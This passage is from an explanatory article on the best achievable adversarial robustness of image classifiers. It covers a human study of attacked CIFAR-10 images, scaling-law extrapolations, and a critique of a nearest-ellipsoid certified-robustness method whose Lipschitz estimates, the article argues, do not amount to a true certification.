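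To estimate how often this happens, they ran a small study in which people classified attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would give the original label to about 90% of all attacked test images. If people also correctly label the 74% that the network gets right, then people chose the original label for about six in ten of the images that fooled it. On that reading, about 16 of the network's 26 percentage points of robust error are its own mistakes, and the other 10 come from images whose original label no longer fits.

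This result also shows that distances between training images can overstate the possible margin. For roughly one image in ten, a perturbation of 0.031 is enough to change what people see. Every CIFAR-10 training image is at least 0.21 from any training image with another label, which suggests that a margin of about 0.1 is possible everywhere. But those distances don't account for the perturbed horse, which is not in the dataset.

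Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar ceiling by a second route. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack to

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The last two terms also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and only E remains. With perfect synthetic images, that remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

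The agreement is suggestive because a network that saw images as people do would stall at the same point. But the estimate extrapolates very far: training the 74% network took somewhat more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and matching people would take an estimated 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The fitted curve also describes only one training method, and the researchers call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures rather than larger scale.

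Human accuracy can underestimate the optimum because people are not optimal classifiers. An attacked image of a horse may still contain traces of the original that a person cannot see but a better classifier could use, in which case the true ceiling is above 90%. Human accuracy can also be too high an estimate, since the attack was optimized against the network and fooled people only as a side effect. An attack optimized against people would probably fool them more often.

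The human figure also depends on which network the attacker targeted. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks on robustly trained networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. As networks improve, more attacked images may therefore lose their original label, and the ceiling measured this way would fall.

A fairer test would compare the network's answer with the correct label of the perturbed image. Zhang and Evans define robust error this way, but applying the definition to a real attack would require people to label the perturbed images. Bartoldson and colleagues instead propose changing the attacks to produce only images that still fit their labels.

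### Gaussian models of features

Many image classifiers start with a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The features may have a much simpler distribution than the pixels. If the features of each class are roughly Gaussian, the optimal rule and its margin have known formulas.

*SynBench* passes synthetic Gaussian classes through a pretrained encoder and compares the class separation in the features with the known optimum for the synthetic inputs. The optimum is exact, but the inputs look nothing like photographs. An encoder trained on photographs may rightly discard patterns that resemble random noise, and the test would then give it a lower score for losing information it doesn't need.

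In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) take an encoder for real images that already has some protection against attacks and train it further to make its features more nearly Gaussian. They then estimate a mean, covariance matrix and prior for each class, and classify with quadratic discriminant analysis, the optimal rule for Gaussian classes with different covariances. They call it a nearest-ellipsoid classifier because the points at a fixed Mahalanobis distance from a mean form an ellipsoid.

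For an image with features z, let m be the lead of the best class over the runner-up, where the score of a class is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance plus terms for its volume and prior. No change to the features shorter than

m / (√(c² + κm) + c)

can alter the output. Here c measures how fast the lead can shrink as z starts to move, and κ how much the boundary can curve towards z. If all classes have the same covariance, κ is zero and the result is m/(2c). With two equally likely classes, this is exactly the distance formula for flat boundaries. For the two classes with a common centre and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the formula gives 1.3, which is also the exact distance.

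This margin is in feature space, but an attacker changes pixels. Multiplying every feature by 10 would make the feature margin ten times as long without changing the classifier's answer to any image. To get a margin in pixels, we need to know how much the encoder can stretch distances. Suppose that, near an image x, the features move at most L times as far as the image does. Then L is a local Lipschitz constant, and a feature margin of R guarantees an input margin of at least R/L. With R = 3 and L = 6, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the output.

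The guarantee holds only if L is an upper bound at every point within the claimed radius. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate L with CLEVER, which samples gradients at random points near the image and extrapolates to the largest one. Random samples can miss a small region where the encoder is much steeper. If the encoder stretches distances by a factor of 30 in a thin layer next to the image, a perturbation of 0.1 could move the features by the full margin of 3, and the claimed radius of 0.5 would be five times too large. The figures are therefore estimates, although the paper calls them certified.

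The theorem that combines the two steps also has a problem. As printed, it multiplies only one of the two terms in the denominator by L, which gives radii up to twice R/L. This may be a misprint, but it matters if the experiments used the same formula.

The paper reports these results on CIFAR-10 for Euclidean perturbations:

| Method | No attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
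| Nearest ellipsoid | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| Best earlier method at radius 1 (2022) | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

The comparison favours the nearest-ellipsoid classifier. The other methods use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer. Their guarantees hold with a confidence that the user can choose in advance, whereas the error in an estimate of L has no limit.

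On ImageNet, the nearest-ellipsoid classifier reached 45.7% at a radius of 1, compared with 67.0% for a method that first cleans the image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The nearest-ellipsoid classifier took 2.7 minutes per image, and the diffusion method took about 36.

The margin formula holds even if the features are not Gaussian, because it depends only on the shape of the decision boundary. Whether the rule is optimal does depend on the Gaussian assumption. Emmanouilidis and colleagues show that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted feature distributions is δ, certified accuracy is at most √(δ/2) lower than it would be with exactly Gaussian features. A divergence of 0.02 therefore lowers certified accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, but at a divergence of 2 the bound is 100 points and guarantees nothing. Small mismatches can add up to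 this level, since a divergence of 0.004 in each of 500 independent features gives a total of 2.

Even with perfectly Gaussian features, the rule would be optimal only among classifiers that use this encoder. The encoder may have discarded information that a more robust classifier could use, and another encoder would give a different reference. Unlike the matching calculation or the human study, the nearest-ellipsoid classifier therefore cannot give an upper bound on achievable robust accuracy. It can give a lower bound, because proving that its robust accuracy is 78% would show that at least 78% is achievable, but the proof would need a verified bound on L instead of the estimate.
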